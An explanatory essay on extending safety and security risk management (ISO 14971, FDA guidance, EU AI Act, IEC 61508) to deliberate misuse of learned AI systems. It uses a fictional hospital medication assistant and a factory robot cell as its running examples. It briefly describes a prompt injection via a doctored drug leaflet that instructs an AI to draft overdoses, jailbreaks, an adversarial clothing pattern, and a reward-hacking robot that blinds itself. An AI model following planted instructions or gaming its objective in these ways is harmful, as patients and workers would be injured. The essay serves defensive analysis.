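# Risk management for the deliberate misuse of learned AI systems

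## Accidents, attacks and systems that learn

Risk management is the organised effort to find how a product or activity can hurt someone, judge how likely and how serious each harm is, and reduce the risks that are too large to accept. Engineers developed many of its methods for machines, power plants, aircraft and medical equipment, mostly with accidents in mind, such as a valve sticking, a nurse misreading a label or a program stopping at the wrong moment.

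AI systems strain those accident methods in two ways. First, some people misuse them, which means deliberately using a system to cause harm, either as its user or by manipulating it from outside. Second, many AI systems are learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that designers wrote, so even the designers have no list of the ways in which such a system can go wrong. People disagree about how far the accident methods apply here, and part of the difficulty is that safety engineers, security engineers and AI developers use the same words differently.

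A fictional hospital's medication assistant helps clarify these terms. It runs on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to respond to text with text. Patients write to it about symptoms, side effects and repeat prescriptions. It reads each message, consults a library of reference documents (dosing tables, treatment guidelines and drug leaflets, some copied from outside websites) and drafts a medication order. A clinician then signs, changes or discards the draft, and no order reaches the pharmacy without a clinician's signature.

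### Harm, hazard and risk

*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards, gives the basic definitions. Harm is injury or damage to people, property or the environment, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. For the medication assistant, the harm might be internal bleeding after an overdose of a blood thinner, and the hazard a draft order with the wrong dose. The draft can cause harm only after a clinician signs it.

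Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. ISO/IEC break the probability down into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of an event that can cause harm, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. In the hospital, these would be the number of patients whose orders begin as drafts, the rate at which orders with wrong doses are signed, and the chance that a pharmacist notices in time.

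A failure mode is a particular way that a component or function can go wrong. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, gives the examples of a valve that does not open and an engine that does not start. It defines failure as the loss of ability to perform as required. So a valve that does not open has failed only if someone required it to open, and it is hard to say that a system has failed when nobody has said what it must do.

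Engineers look for such things through hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system can cause harm. Then they add risk controls, measures that lower the probability or severity of a harm. ISO/IEC rank safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last, because built-in safety tends to keep working, while guards can break or people can defeat them, and users may ignore instructions. The hospital could keep the most dangerous drugs out of the assistant's reach, have a conventional program block any dose above a fixed limit, or print a warning on each draft. The risk that remains after these controls is the residual risk, a term used in both the general guide and ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the risk management standard for medical equipment.

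Residual risk is never zero, even for a system that meets the standards. ISO/IEC warn that the public takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, when it means protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm. The limit to recognised hazards matters little for a valve, but it matters much more for a system whose hazards nobody can list, because that system could be called safe while it still has hazards nobody has recognised.

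### The risk sum

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that a risk is a set of triplets. Each triplet answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? When the answers are numbers, an analyst can multiply and add them. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, write the result in its usual form:

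$$R = \sum_{i \in W} f_i c_i$$

$R$ is the total risk per year, $W$ is the list of possible adverse events, $f_i$ is the estimated frequency of event $i$ per year, and $c_i$ is its consequence each time it happens.

Suppose the hospital fails to catch four wrong doses a year, each adding five days to a patient's stay, and one order for the wrong patient every two years, adding thirty days. The risk is then $R = 4 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 30 = 35$ patient-days a year. A second check that stops three of every four wrong doses would reduce the total to 20, which is the residual risk. If another measure at the same price would halve the wrong-patient orders, the hospital can compare the 7.5 days a year it would save with the 15 saved by the second check, and choose the second check.

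The sum requires a complete list of events. An event missing from $W$ adds nothing to $R$, however severe it is, and the omission can't be detected from the calculation. Kaplan and Garrick recognized this problem and extended their definition to address it. Gutfraind and Bier observe that the method works well when analysts have clearly identified the bad outcomes and mainly need to estimate their probabilities. It works much less well when nobody can list the outcomes.

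It also assumes stable frequencies. Last year's count of wrong doses is a guide to next year's only if the causes of wrong doses stay much the same. The calculation above also assumed that checking doses would not change the rate of wrong-patient orders. That is often reasonable for accidents, since a tired clinician does not respond to a new dose check by confusing more patients. But an attacker blocked by the dose check might switch to causing wrong-patient orders. Some analysts go further and object to putting probabilities on attacks at all.

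### How safety and security engineering grew apart

Safety engineering has been a discipline for more than seventy years, according to Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*. Safety engineers assume that failures are random and unintentional and that the operator means well. They value openness, because sharing what went wrong can prevent the next accident. Security engineers assume intelligent opponents who keep finding new ways to attack, and they accept secrecy as a legitimate defence. These approaches can conflict when a system has to be certified as safe. Its makers must set out a transparent argument for why it will not cause harm, and Johnson and Kelly point out that the same argument shows an attacker where the system is weak.

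Governments built the same division into their institutions. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how negotiators treated nuclear safety and nuclear security as separate subjects. The United States often found it easier to share safety techniques with other countries, because sharing security techniques could expose its own vulnerabilities. In aviation, safety rules cover the aircraft and its operation, while security rules cover passenger screening and cockpit doors. The US Food and Drug Administration already had a risk management framework for medical devices, but in 2014 it had to issue separate guidance to make sure manufacturers considered cybersecurity, and Congress passed legislation on this in 2022.

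AI research inherited the split between safety and security. A US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded defences against attack under a separate programme. Qi and colleagues searched Touvron and co-authors' 2023 technical report on a language model and found 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security". None of the five referred to the model's security.

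Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each have one word for both safety and security, which adds to the confusion. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes a separate Chinese term for security, on the grounds that safety work starts from hazards and intolerable risk, while security work starts from assets, threats and protective mechanisms.

Safety and security differ partly because of habit and bureaucracy, but they also solve different mathematical problems. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates this with an example from communications. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a number that anyone can compute from the message by a public rule. Bob computes it again, and if the numbers differ, he knows that noise has corrupted the message. But an opponent on the line can alter the message and attach a new checksum that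 matches, so Bob notices nothing. For Bob to detect the change, Alice needs to attach a code that depends on a secret key.

Qi and colleagues state the general version. In much safety work, designers minimise expected loss over a fairly stable distribution of situations. Write $\theta$ for the design, $x$ for a situation that the system meets, $D$ for the distribution of such situations and $L$ for the loss. The safety problem is then

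$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[L(\theta, x)]$$

In security work an opponent chooses the situation. If $A$ is the set of situations that the opponent can bring about, the problem becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{x \in A} \; L(\theta, x)$$

This is a min-max game, in which the defender picks the design that makes the worst attack as mild as possible. The difference is clearest with rare faults. Qi and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls a route can exploit a failure every time, even if it would happen by accident only once in a million times. Suppose the medication assistant handles half a million messages a year and misplaces a decimal point when it reads an odd phrase that occurs by chance in one message per million. The error would happen by accident about once every two years, but someone who has found the phrase could cause it every day.

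The distinction between accidents and attacks also applies to how developers restrain language models. Developers collect requests that a model should refuse and train it to refuse them, which lowers the average rate of bad answers to requests of that sort. Attackers then get round the training with jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model ignore its restrictions. Qi and colleagues argue that the training is still useful because it reduces accidental harm. It leaves the problem of deliberate attacks largely unsolved, so a fair test has to score the two separately.

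The min-max picture can also be far too pessimistic. Real attackers have limited money and patience, and most people who could attack a hospital never do. Johnson and Kelly remark that when an attack has not happened, the reason is more often a lack of motive than a lack of means. A defender who prepares only for the worst possible opponent may also neglect cheap measures that would stop ordinary mistakes. The line between accidents and attacks is not sharp either, since some users feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement.

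### Two kinds of exploitation

In 2014 attackers tricked their way into the control systems of a German steel mill and altered them so that the plant was no longer safe. *Formalized Risk Assessment for Safety and Security* (2017) cites the case as an example of a danger that separate safety and security assessments may miss. The attack is also a clear example of one kind of exploitation, in which an outsider manipulates a system against the people who rely on it.

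The medication assistant can be attacked in the same way. An attacker could gain access to a website from which the hospital copies drug leaflets and add to one of them an instruction for any AI system reading it to treat ten times the normal dose as standard. Because the model receives both documents and instructions as text, it could follow the added instruction and draft the overdose. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and Lin and colleagues class it as a security breach that can lead to a safety failure. The overdose would violate the hospital's requirement for correct doses, a failure mode that a safety engineer would recognise despite its unusual cause.

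In the other kind of exploitation, a user turns a working system against third parties. For example, a man convincingly describes to the assistant a sleep disorder he does not have. The assistant interprets his message correctly, finds the right guideline and drafts an order for the sedative it recommends. The clinician sees a sensible order and signs it. The man then uses the sedative to drug someone else. Every part of the system performed as required, so an analyst who examines how each component might fail will miss this case.

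Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, separates risks in which a model fails at something people want from risks in which it succeeds at something they do not want. For the second kind, Chin treats the model's capability as the hazard. A model with a strong command of biology can help both medical researchers and someone who wants to make a weapon. Removing this hazard would also remove the model's usefulness, whereas a mechanical fault such as a sticking valve can usually be fixed without making the equipment less useful.

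The usual definitions disagree on whether the user's trick lies outside safety engineering. Qi and colleagues say that safety typically protects the world from the system, while security protects the system from attackers. By that test the drugging is a safety matter, since the system was never damaged and the victim stood outside it. Lin and colleagues sort by intent, which makes it a security matter, yet they define AI security as resilience against attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, and the man attacked none of these. Safety standards do have a category for reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the maker did not intend but could readily predict from human behaviour, though how much deliberate harm it covers is a separate question.

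A developer can make more kinds of misuse count as system failures by adding requirements. If the assistant must refuse to discuss lethal doses, a user who persuades it to discuss them has caused a failure. Critics of jailbreak research object that the forbidden answers are often naive and impractical, so they do little harm. Qi and colleagues reply that the restriction itself is worth defending because the models it applies to will become more capable. Their argument is stronger, but it helps only with requests that look wrong. The man who invented a sleep disorder sent a message that an honest patient could have sent word for word.

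### Why a learned system's failure modes are not fixed in advance

Engineers can list the failure modes of a valve because they know what it is for, it has few parts, and its design stays the same. Failure mode and effects analysis, a standard method of hazard analysis, relies on these conditions. The analyst divides a system into elements and records how each can fail, why, and with what effect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that the most general and capable AI systems strain methods that engineers developed for bounded, deterministic systems.

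Nobody can fully specify what counts as a good answer to every message a patient might send. Developers instead train the model towards something they can score, and the model can score well without doing what they intended. Qi and colleagues give the example of a robot whose goal is an environment free of messes, and which disables its own vision so that it finds none. Since a failure is a departure from what someone required, a list of failures will omit any that the requirements don't cover.

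Testers cannot fill those gaps by trying every possible message. Even with only twenty words per message and ten plausible words at each position, there are $10^{20}$ messages, and a laboratory that tried a million every second would need about three million years. With conventional software, testers can read the code, see which inputs it handles alike and try a few from each group, but a learned model has no such visible groups. Ziosi and colleagues report that results can be highly sensitive to small differences in prompting, so a correct answer to one wording is weak evidence that the model will answer another wording correctly.

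Outputs are easier to specify than inputs. An order has a drug, a dose and a patient, and a conventional program can check every dose against a limit, regardless of what misled the model. Narrow products like the medication assistant benefit from this much more than general-purpose chatbots do. However, such a check would not catch the sedative, which was the right drug at the right dose.

The system under test also changes. Retraining adjusts a model's internal numbers together, so fixing one behaviour can alter another, and test results for the old version may not hold for the new one. Lin and colleagues describe a cycle in which a fix for one weakness opens a subtler one. Behaviour can change even when the model stays the same because, as Ziosi and colleagues stress, what it can do depends on the wording of requests, the tools connected to it and the software around it. If the hospital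 later lets the assistant read laboratory results, the assistant can fail in new ways, and attackers gain another place to plant text.

Some abilities become apparent only after release. Ziosi and colleagues explain that tests before release can miss them because evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will have. A late discovery in ordinary equipment is usually a defect that somebody overlooked, but in a learned system it may be a skill that is useful to most of the people who find it. When the capability itself is the hazard, it can be present from the first day without appearing on any list of hazards.

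## Extending medical device risk management

People who want to extend medical device safety standards to deliberate misuse start from the fact that attacks and accidents can cause the same injury. An overdose of a blood thinner causes the same bleeding whether the medication assistant misread a decimal point or someone planted a false dose in a drug leaflet. Device makers already have a process for working out how a product can injure someone, with competent staff and written records that inspectors can check. They can record malicious causes in the same place as faults such as a broken sensor, and a fixed dose limit can block the overdose in both cases. A separate process with its own staff would repeat much of this work and might miss injuries that require both an attacker and an ordinary human mistake.

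The process comes from ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (ISO, 2019). ISO confirmed this edition in March 2025, so it is still current. The standard covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment, so it would cover the medication assistant.

### The process step by step

Suppose a company makes the assistant and supplies it to several hospitals. Before it analyses any risks, the company must write a plan that includes its criteria for acceptable risk. ISO (2019) doesn't set an acceptable level. Each manufacturer sets its own criteria, and its top management must take account of regulations and current good practice. The plan must also include criteria for risks whose probability nobody can estimate, which matters a great deal for attacks.

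The analysis begins with the intended use. For the assistant, this might be drafting common prescriptions for registered adult patients, with a clinician reading every draft. The company must also record reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a patient describing a relative's symptoms as his own or a clinician signing a batch of drafts without reading them.

The company uses these records to identify hazards, and ISO requires it to consider normal conditions as well as faults. This helps with deliberate misuse, because the company could find cases like the man who made up a sleep disorder to obtain a sedative when it looks for hazards in normal use.

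ISO 14971 also defines a hazardous situation as a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. For the assistant, one arises when a clinician signs a draft with a wrong dose. The company has to trace the foreseeable sequences of events that lead to such a situation. A sequence can start at any point in the product's life, including routine maintenance, so one could start when the hospital copied a doctored leaflet into its library.

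The company then estimates the risk of each hazardous situation and compares it with the criteria in its plan. If the risk is too high, the company adds controls in the usual order, from safe design down to information for users. This order suits deliberate misuse at least as well as accidents. A printed warning may help a tired clinician, but an attacker has no reason to heed it. A safer design, such as a library that excludes outside websites, leaves the attacker nowhere to plant the leaflet.

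The company must also verify that each control is in place and that it works. ISO suggests that this can include testing with users. Testing with ordinary users can show whether a dose limit catches slips, but it reveals little about whether the limit stops someone trying to get round it. To find that out, the company needs testers who attack the product. If a control is meant to stop attacks, the duty to verify its effectiveness arguably already requires such testers.

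If the company can't practicably reduce a risk any further, it weighs the residual risk against the medical benefit. It must also look for new risks that its controls have created. Both steps are difficult in the sedative case, because refusing every request for a sedative would protect possible victims but leave honest patients untreated. In many medical trade-offs the same patient receives the benefit and bears the risk, but here patients benefit while the injury falls on someone who never chose to use the assistant. ISO notes that people perceive a risk differently when exposure to it seems involuntary, but this doesn't settle how many such injuries a company should accept.

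After selling a product, the company has to collect information about its use, review it for anything relevant to safety and act on it. This may be the most useful step for a learned system, since some of its abilities become apparent only after release. But it depends on someone connecting the injury with the product. Someone drugged with a correctly prescribed sedative would go to a doctor or the police, and neither would have an obvious reason to tell a software company.

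### Whether the standard covers intentional misuse

Under ISO 14971, misuse is reasonably foreseeable if it can result from "readily predictable human behaviour", and ISO notes that it "can be intentional or unintentional". The standard covers injury to users and other people as well as patients.

Intentional misuse is not always malicious. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device regulation, gives the example of a hospital technician who disables a respirator's alarms so that they stop distracting people. It discusses this example under "abnormal use", a category that comes from the separate usability standard for medical devices and also includes sabotage. ISO 14971 has no such category in which a manufacturer could set aside every attacker. If the manufacturer can readily predict an act, the standard's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse gives no reason to exclude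 it just because the person meant harm.

A stranger who edits a leaflet on an outside website is not using the assistant, so the definition of misuse doesn't clearly cover him. But ISO includes data and systems security among the kinds of risk the process covers, so the process still applies to his edit. The companion guidance also comes close to stating outright that attacks are one more source of hazard. Its Indian national edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023), has consecutive entries on hazardous situations arising from random faults, systematic faults and security vulnerabilities.

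So the standard covers misuse that the company can foresee, whatever the motive. A patient who lies to get a sedative is easy to foresee, since doctors have long dealt with such patients. It is harder to foresee the odd string of characters that makes one version of one model ignore its instructions, at least until somebody publishes it. The company can foresee that some such string exists without knowing what it is. It could write "hostile text of unknown form" in its file, but that entry would give its engineers very little to design against.

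### Two probabilities

Device makers commonly split the probability of harm into two parts. $P_1$ is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and $P_2$ is the probability that the hazardous situation then leads to harm. If people use the product $N$ times a year, the expected number of harms is

$$H = N \times P_1 \times P_2$$

The split is practical because the evidence for $P_1$ and $P_2$ comes from different sources. Software tests and records of signed orders help estimate $P_1$, while pharmacists and doctors know more about $P_2$.

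Suppose the hospitals use the assistant 1 million times a year. A clinician signs a wrong dose in 1 of every 10,000 uses, and 1 in 100 of those orders injures a patient because the pharmacist misses the error and the dose is far enough off to matter. The result is 100 wrong orders and one injury a year. Now add 200 uses in which somebody tries to cause a wrong dose, and suppose half succeed. They produce another 100 wrong orders and, with the same $P_2$, another injury, so targeted uses cause half of the harm while making up 0.02% of all use.

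| Kind of use | Uses a year | $P_1$ | $P_2$ | Injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| Targeted | 200 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| Targeted, with doses chosen to look normal | 200 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 | 10 |

This helps the case for extension, since the ordinary arithmetic can include attacks. But targeted use needs its own line in the file, because an average over all uses would hide it. If the company pooled all uses, it would record a $P_1$ of about 2 in 10,000, which looks like a slightly less accurate product. A reviewer who drew 10,000 uses at random would expect to find only two targeted ones. Tests before release would contain none unless somebody wrote them on purpose.

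The table's last row assumes that the two probabilities are linked. $P_2$ may be low for accidents partly because many accidental errors produce absurd doses, which a pharmacist notices. An attacker can pick a dose that looks normal but is wrong for a particular patient. If this raises $P_2$ to 1 in 10, the same 200 attempts cause ten injuries.

The figure of 200 attempts is also much less reliable than the figure of 1 million uses. The company can count uses, and accidents rise roughly in proportion to them. The number of attempts depends on how many people want to cause harm and how widely a working method has spread. If someone posts such a method online, 200 attempts could become 2,000 without any change in the product.

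### Exploitability in place of likelihood

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concludes in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, issued on 3 February 2026, that manufacturers cannot estimate the likelihood of an attack, whether from historical data or by modelling. It says they should instead rate exploitability, meaning how easily someone could take advantage of a weakness. *The Notion of Security Risk* argues more broadly that probability does not belong in the concept of security risk at all.

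The February text is a light revision of one from June 2025. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA revised it mainly to align it with new quality rules for device makers. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) still treated it as the latest version in June 2026 and noted that its recommendations are not binding. The law Congress passed in 2022 is binding, and since March 2023 companies seeking to market a device with software that can connect to the internet have generally had to show the FDA how they keep it secure.

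The FDA wants two linked assessments, one for safety and one for security. For the details it refers manufacturers to two documents from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body. AAMI TIR57 describes a security risk management process and how it and the safety process inform each other. ANSI/AAMI SW96 sets requirements for managing security risk over a device's whole life, within the framework of ISO 14971. The medical sector has therefore extended ISO 14971 mainly by building a second, similar process for security, rather than by simply adding attackers to the existing safety process.

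The security assessment draws on a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want and how they might do it. The FDA advises manufacturers to assume that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay anything sent over it. Manufacturers then rate each weakness. Before release, they can either assume the worst case and add controls, or justify a less severe rating that will hold for the device's whole life. The second option is demanding because the FDA expects weaknesses to become easier to exploit over time. If a hired tester could break in, others will probably find it easier later. The FDA wants manufacturers to design out any weakness already listed in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

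The FDA also counts the exploitation of known vulnerabilities among a device's "reasonably foreseeable failure modes". This removes most of the doubt about whether an attack was foreseeable when it uses a weakness somebody has already found. The idea of a known vulnerability fits learned systems less well than conventional software, where such a vulnerability usually has a catalogue entry, a list of affected versions and often a patch. Prompt injection is a known class of attack, but a particular wording that works may be known only to the person who wrote it, and the company has no patch that removes the whole class.

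ISO 14971 provides for cases where a manufacturer cannot estimate a probability, although the FDA remarks that working without probabilities is not the standard's fundamental approach. In these cases, the manufacturer must list the possible consequences and use the list in deciding on controls. ISO also accepts a conservative estimate when data are limited. The company could assume that every targeted attempt gets a wrong dose signed and design for $200 \times 1 \times 0.01 = 2$ injuries a year, but it would still have to guess the figure of 200.

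### What the handover can lose

The FDA asks manufacturers to document how they transfer security risks into the safety assessment, but lets them choose the method. In a hypothetical case, the company's security team discovers that anyone who can edit one outside website can change the doses that the assistant drafts. The team's report describes the route and the access an attacker needs, and rates the weakness as easy to exploit.

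A safety engineer has to turn this into an entry with a hazard, a sequence of events, a hazardous situation, a severity and a probability. Severity carries over well, because the overdose would do the same damage whatever its cause. The exploitability rating has no obvious field in the entry. It doesn't establish how often an attack will happen, since people may ignore an easy weakness and one determined person may spend months exploiting a very hard one. The engineer may still translate "easy to exploit" as "frequent". If the company's conversion table turns a medium rating into 1 in 10,000 uses, the file will contain an unmeasured figure that looks just like the measured rate of dosing errors on the next line.

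A risk entry describes one sequence of events, so it can miss an attacker's ability to switch targets. It can look closed once the company has secured the leaflets, even if the same attacker would turn to patient messages. Injuries from one attack also tend to cluster, since a single false leaflet could reach every patient on that drug within a week, and a yearly average does not show this. The security team expects the weakness to become easier to exploit, but the safety entry keeps its old value until someone reopens it.

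Some security findings that matter for patient safety may never reach the safety team. For example, leaked patient records would show an attacker which patients take blood thinners, which could help the attacker harm them. A safety engineer might still reasonably leave the leak to the security team, because it injures nobody directly.

The FDA tries to limit such losses. It asks manufacturers to document how the threat model, the risk assessment and the tests connect, and to make sure that a control for a security risk does not create a new safety risk, or vice versa. For example, a login that locks after three wrong passwords stops someone guessing, but it can also lock out a doctor in an emergency. These requests are sensible and help a reviewer find the original security report, but they don't settle what an exploitability rating means when it is entered in a column for probabilities.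 Other engineers avoid this translation by analysing safety and security in one model from the start.

### Guidance for machine learning, without language models

In June, ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, a technical specification on how to apply ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning. BSI, the British standards body, lists its subjects as training data, bias, explainability, autonomy, cybersecurity, continuous learning and drift in a model's performance. ISO stated in the final draft that the document neither creates a new process nor adds to the requirements of ISO 14971.

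Some of ISO's advice would help with misuse. ISO recommends that the risk management team include people who can identify security controls for devices connected to the internet or other equipment. It also recommends that manufacturers decide what performance they will accept before they see any test results, because the results could influence the decision. Deciding first would also help a company that pays testers to attack its product, since the company might be tempted to call a 5% attack success rate acceptable after a test has produced one.

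Medical device testing carries over less well to deliberate misuse. ISO defines test data as data, separate from the training data, that the manufacturer uses to assess the model. This separation guards against a model that fits its training examples too closely. But if both sets come from ordinary patients, good results only show that the model handles other ordinary patients' inputs well. They don't show how it handles inputs from an attacker, who will deliberately write differently.

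The new ISO guidance excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, so it has limited relevance to the medication assistant. The exclusion applies only to the guidance, and the company must still follow ISO 14971 if it claims to meet that standard. However, it has to work out for itself how the standard's steps apply to a system that takes its instructions and its reference material in the same form.

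### The EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, requires a similar risk management process throughout the life of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those in medical devices. Providers must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate the risks that may arise from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, take account of data from monitoring after sale, and adopt measures against the risks. The order of preference for these measures is much the same as in ISO 14971, with design first and information and training for those who deploy the system last.

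The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The inclusion of other systems makes this part broader than ISO's definition, and it could cover a software agent that somebody has directed to interact with the assistant. Unlike ISO's definition, the Act's has no note about intention. Its wording doesn't exclude malicious users, but a provider has a little more room to argue that attackers fall outside it. Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The company might argue that a patient who lies convincingly to a clinician is not such a risk.

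Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It also names attacks specific to learned systems, such as tampering with training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The planted leaflet fits this description fairly well. The man who wants the sedative does not, because he is an authorised user and alters nothing, so any duty to consider him must come from Article 9.

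The same division could easily reappear in the technical standards that support the Act. In *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a report on the draft Act written for the EU's cybersecurity agency, Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) warned that standards projects for AI and for cybersecurity might each handle trustworthiness separately. They wanted the risk assessment of every high-risk system to include the cybersecurity risks specific to its intended use.

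*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July gave providers more time to prepare by postponing the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, and the Act as adopted in 2024 placed medical devices in that group.

### Products without a fixed purpose

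The process in ISO 14971 and the duties in Article 9 both start from a statement of intended use. A general-purpose language model has no obvious statement of this kind. If its developer intends it for any lawful task, the intended use rules out almost nothing that an engineer could analyse. If the developer names a few tasks, nearly everything else people do with it becomes misuse that the developer has to foresee, and most of it is harmless. Ziosi and colleagues note that most AI risk standards were written for narrow systems. They describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature, especially for the most capable general-purpose systems, and find that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

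The reply is that ISO 14971 places the duty on whoever makes the device, and a device maker can choose a bounded use even if the model inside has none. Under ISO's definition, a company that offers a device under its own name is the manufacturer, even if someone else designed it. Assembling other products for a medical purpose can also count as manufacture. Anyone who changes a device's intended use and offers the modified device under their own name becomes its manufacturer. On this view, a general model is like a motor. Nobody can list everything a motor might do, but the maker of an infusion pump can analyse what the motor does inside the pump.

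This is a good reply for products like the medication assistant, provided the company enforces the limits as well as writing them down. A conventional program can check the model's output, accept only orders for drugs on an approved list, and discard everything else. Instructing the model to discuss only prescriptions is a much weaker limit, because an attacker can try to write prompts that override the instruction. The motor comparison is also weakest here, since no one can change a motor's function by giving it new instructions.

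A manufacturer also depends on its software supplier. The FDA wants manufacturers to assess purchased software for security risk and to plan for updating or replacing it when support ends. If a manufacturer accesses a language model over the internet, the supplier may retrain the model, and the test results in the safety file would then apply to a version no longer in use. The manufacturer can ask for a contract that keeps the model unchanged, but it may then have to go without fixes for newly discovered weaknesses until it has repeated its tests.

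Even a well-enforced boundary protects people only from misuse of that one device. If the assistant refuses to discuss how to drug someone, the man can ask a general-purpose chatbot. The hospital supplier's safety file could be complete and accurate, but the answer would come from a product the file doesn't cover. That product's developer is subject to separate duties for general-purpose models.

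## Extending industrial functional safety

Factory machines usually have a narrow purpose, unlike general-purpose chatbots. In a hypothetical robot cell, for example, a robot arm lifts car doors onto a conveyor inside a fenced area, which workers enter through a gap in the fence to clear jams. A camera films the gap, and a learned detector classifies each image as containing a person or not. If the detector finds a person, a controller stops the arm. Because the detector has one task and two possible outputs, engineers can define exactly what counts as a failure.

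Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, attribute part of the large safety gains in nuclear power and aviation to rigorous risk modelling, and want AI developers to adapt the same tools. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, stress that these tools assess a system in the setting where people will use it. A humanoid robot in a care home may need to limit its force because frail residents move unpredictably. If the same robot works in a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the best control may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

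Software doesn't wear out, so its faults are design mistakes present from the start. Engineers have been developing methods against such mistakes since the 1980s. A learned detector's errors are also built in. If they are treated as design mistakes too, an attack is just another way to trigger a flaw that the maker should have kept out, and the rules for software are a sensible place to start.

### Integrity levels

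The main standard is IEC 61508, which covers electrical and programmable systems that keep equipment safe. According to The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?*, related standards apply its principles to process plants, nuclear power, machinery and cars. The basic unit of IEC 61508 is the safety function, an action that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. In the robot cell, the safety function would be stopping the arm within half a second when a person enters the gap.

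Engineers work out how much the safety function must reduce the risk and assign the function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Each level is a range of failure probability. For functions that act once a year or less, such as a plant's emergency shutdown, the range is expressed as the average chance of failure when the function is needed. For functions that act more often, it is expressed as dangerous failures per hour.

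| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

Workers enter the cell every day, so the hourly failure rates apply. If the cell runs 6,000 hours a year and its stop function barely meets SIL 2, engineers expect $6{,}000 \times 10^{-6} = 0.006$ dangerous failures a year, or about one every 170 years.

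These figures describe random hardware failures, such as a relay that welds shut, whose rates engineers can estimate from data on similar parts. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design or maintenance, and they recur whenever the same conditions recur. For these, IEC 61508 requires more rigorous design, review and testing at higher integrity levels, and rates the result as "systematic capability", but it sets no failure rate. Software described as suitable for SIL 2 may therefore have no measured failure rate. IEC's draft of the next edition clarifies the difference between the integrity level a function requires and the systematic capability its makers achieve.

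An attack on the detector would exploit a systematic failure. For example, the detector might miss anyone wearing a certain printed pattern. That pattern might never turn up by chance, but someone who wants to injure a worker could give him a jacket with that pattern. The arm would then fail to stop each time he entered wearing it, and the figure of one failure in 170 years would not measure his risk.

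The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 includes reasonably foreseeable malevolent or unauthorised action in the hazard analysis, and recommends a security threat analysis if the team finds any. But the standard's integrity bands provide no way to include the result of that analysis.

### What the standards ask of machine learning

The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still current but predates modern machine learning. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third. The 2010 edition's software part lists artificial intelligence as a technique for correcting faults and advises against it at SIL 2 and above, but it offers no method for showing that a trained model is good enough for a safety function. The standard's usual methods trace each requirement through the design to the code, but a trained detector has no line of code that corresponds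 to "a person kneeling behind a crate".

The maker could instead test the detector for long enough to put an upper bound on its failure rate. If a test of $n$ hours produces no dangerous failure, the maker can be 95% confident that the rate is below about $3/n$ per hour. Showing a rate below $10^{-6}$ per hour therefore takes 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. A thousand cells running day and night would take about four months, which is expensive but possible. However, the result only applies to conditions like those in the test, which would not include a person wearing the jacket.

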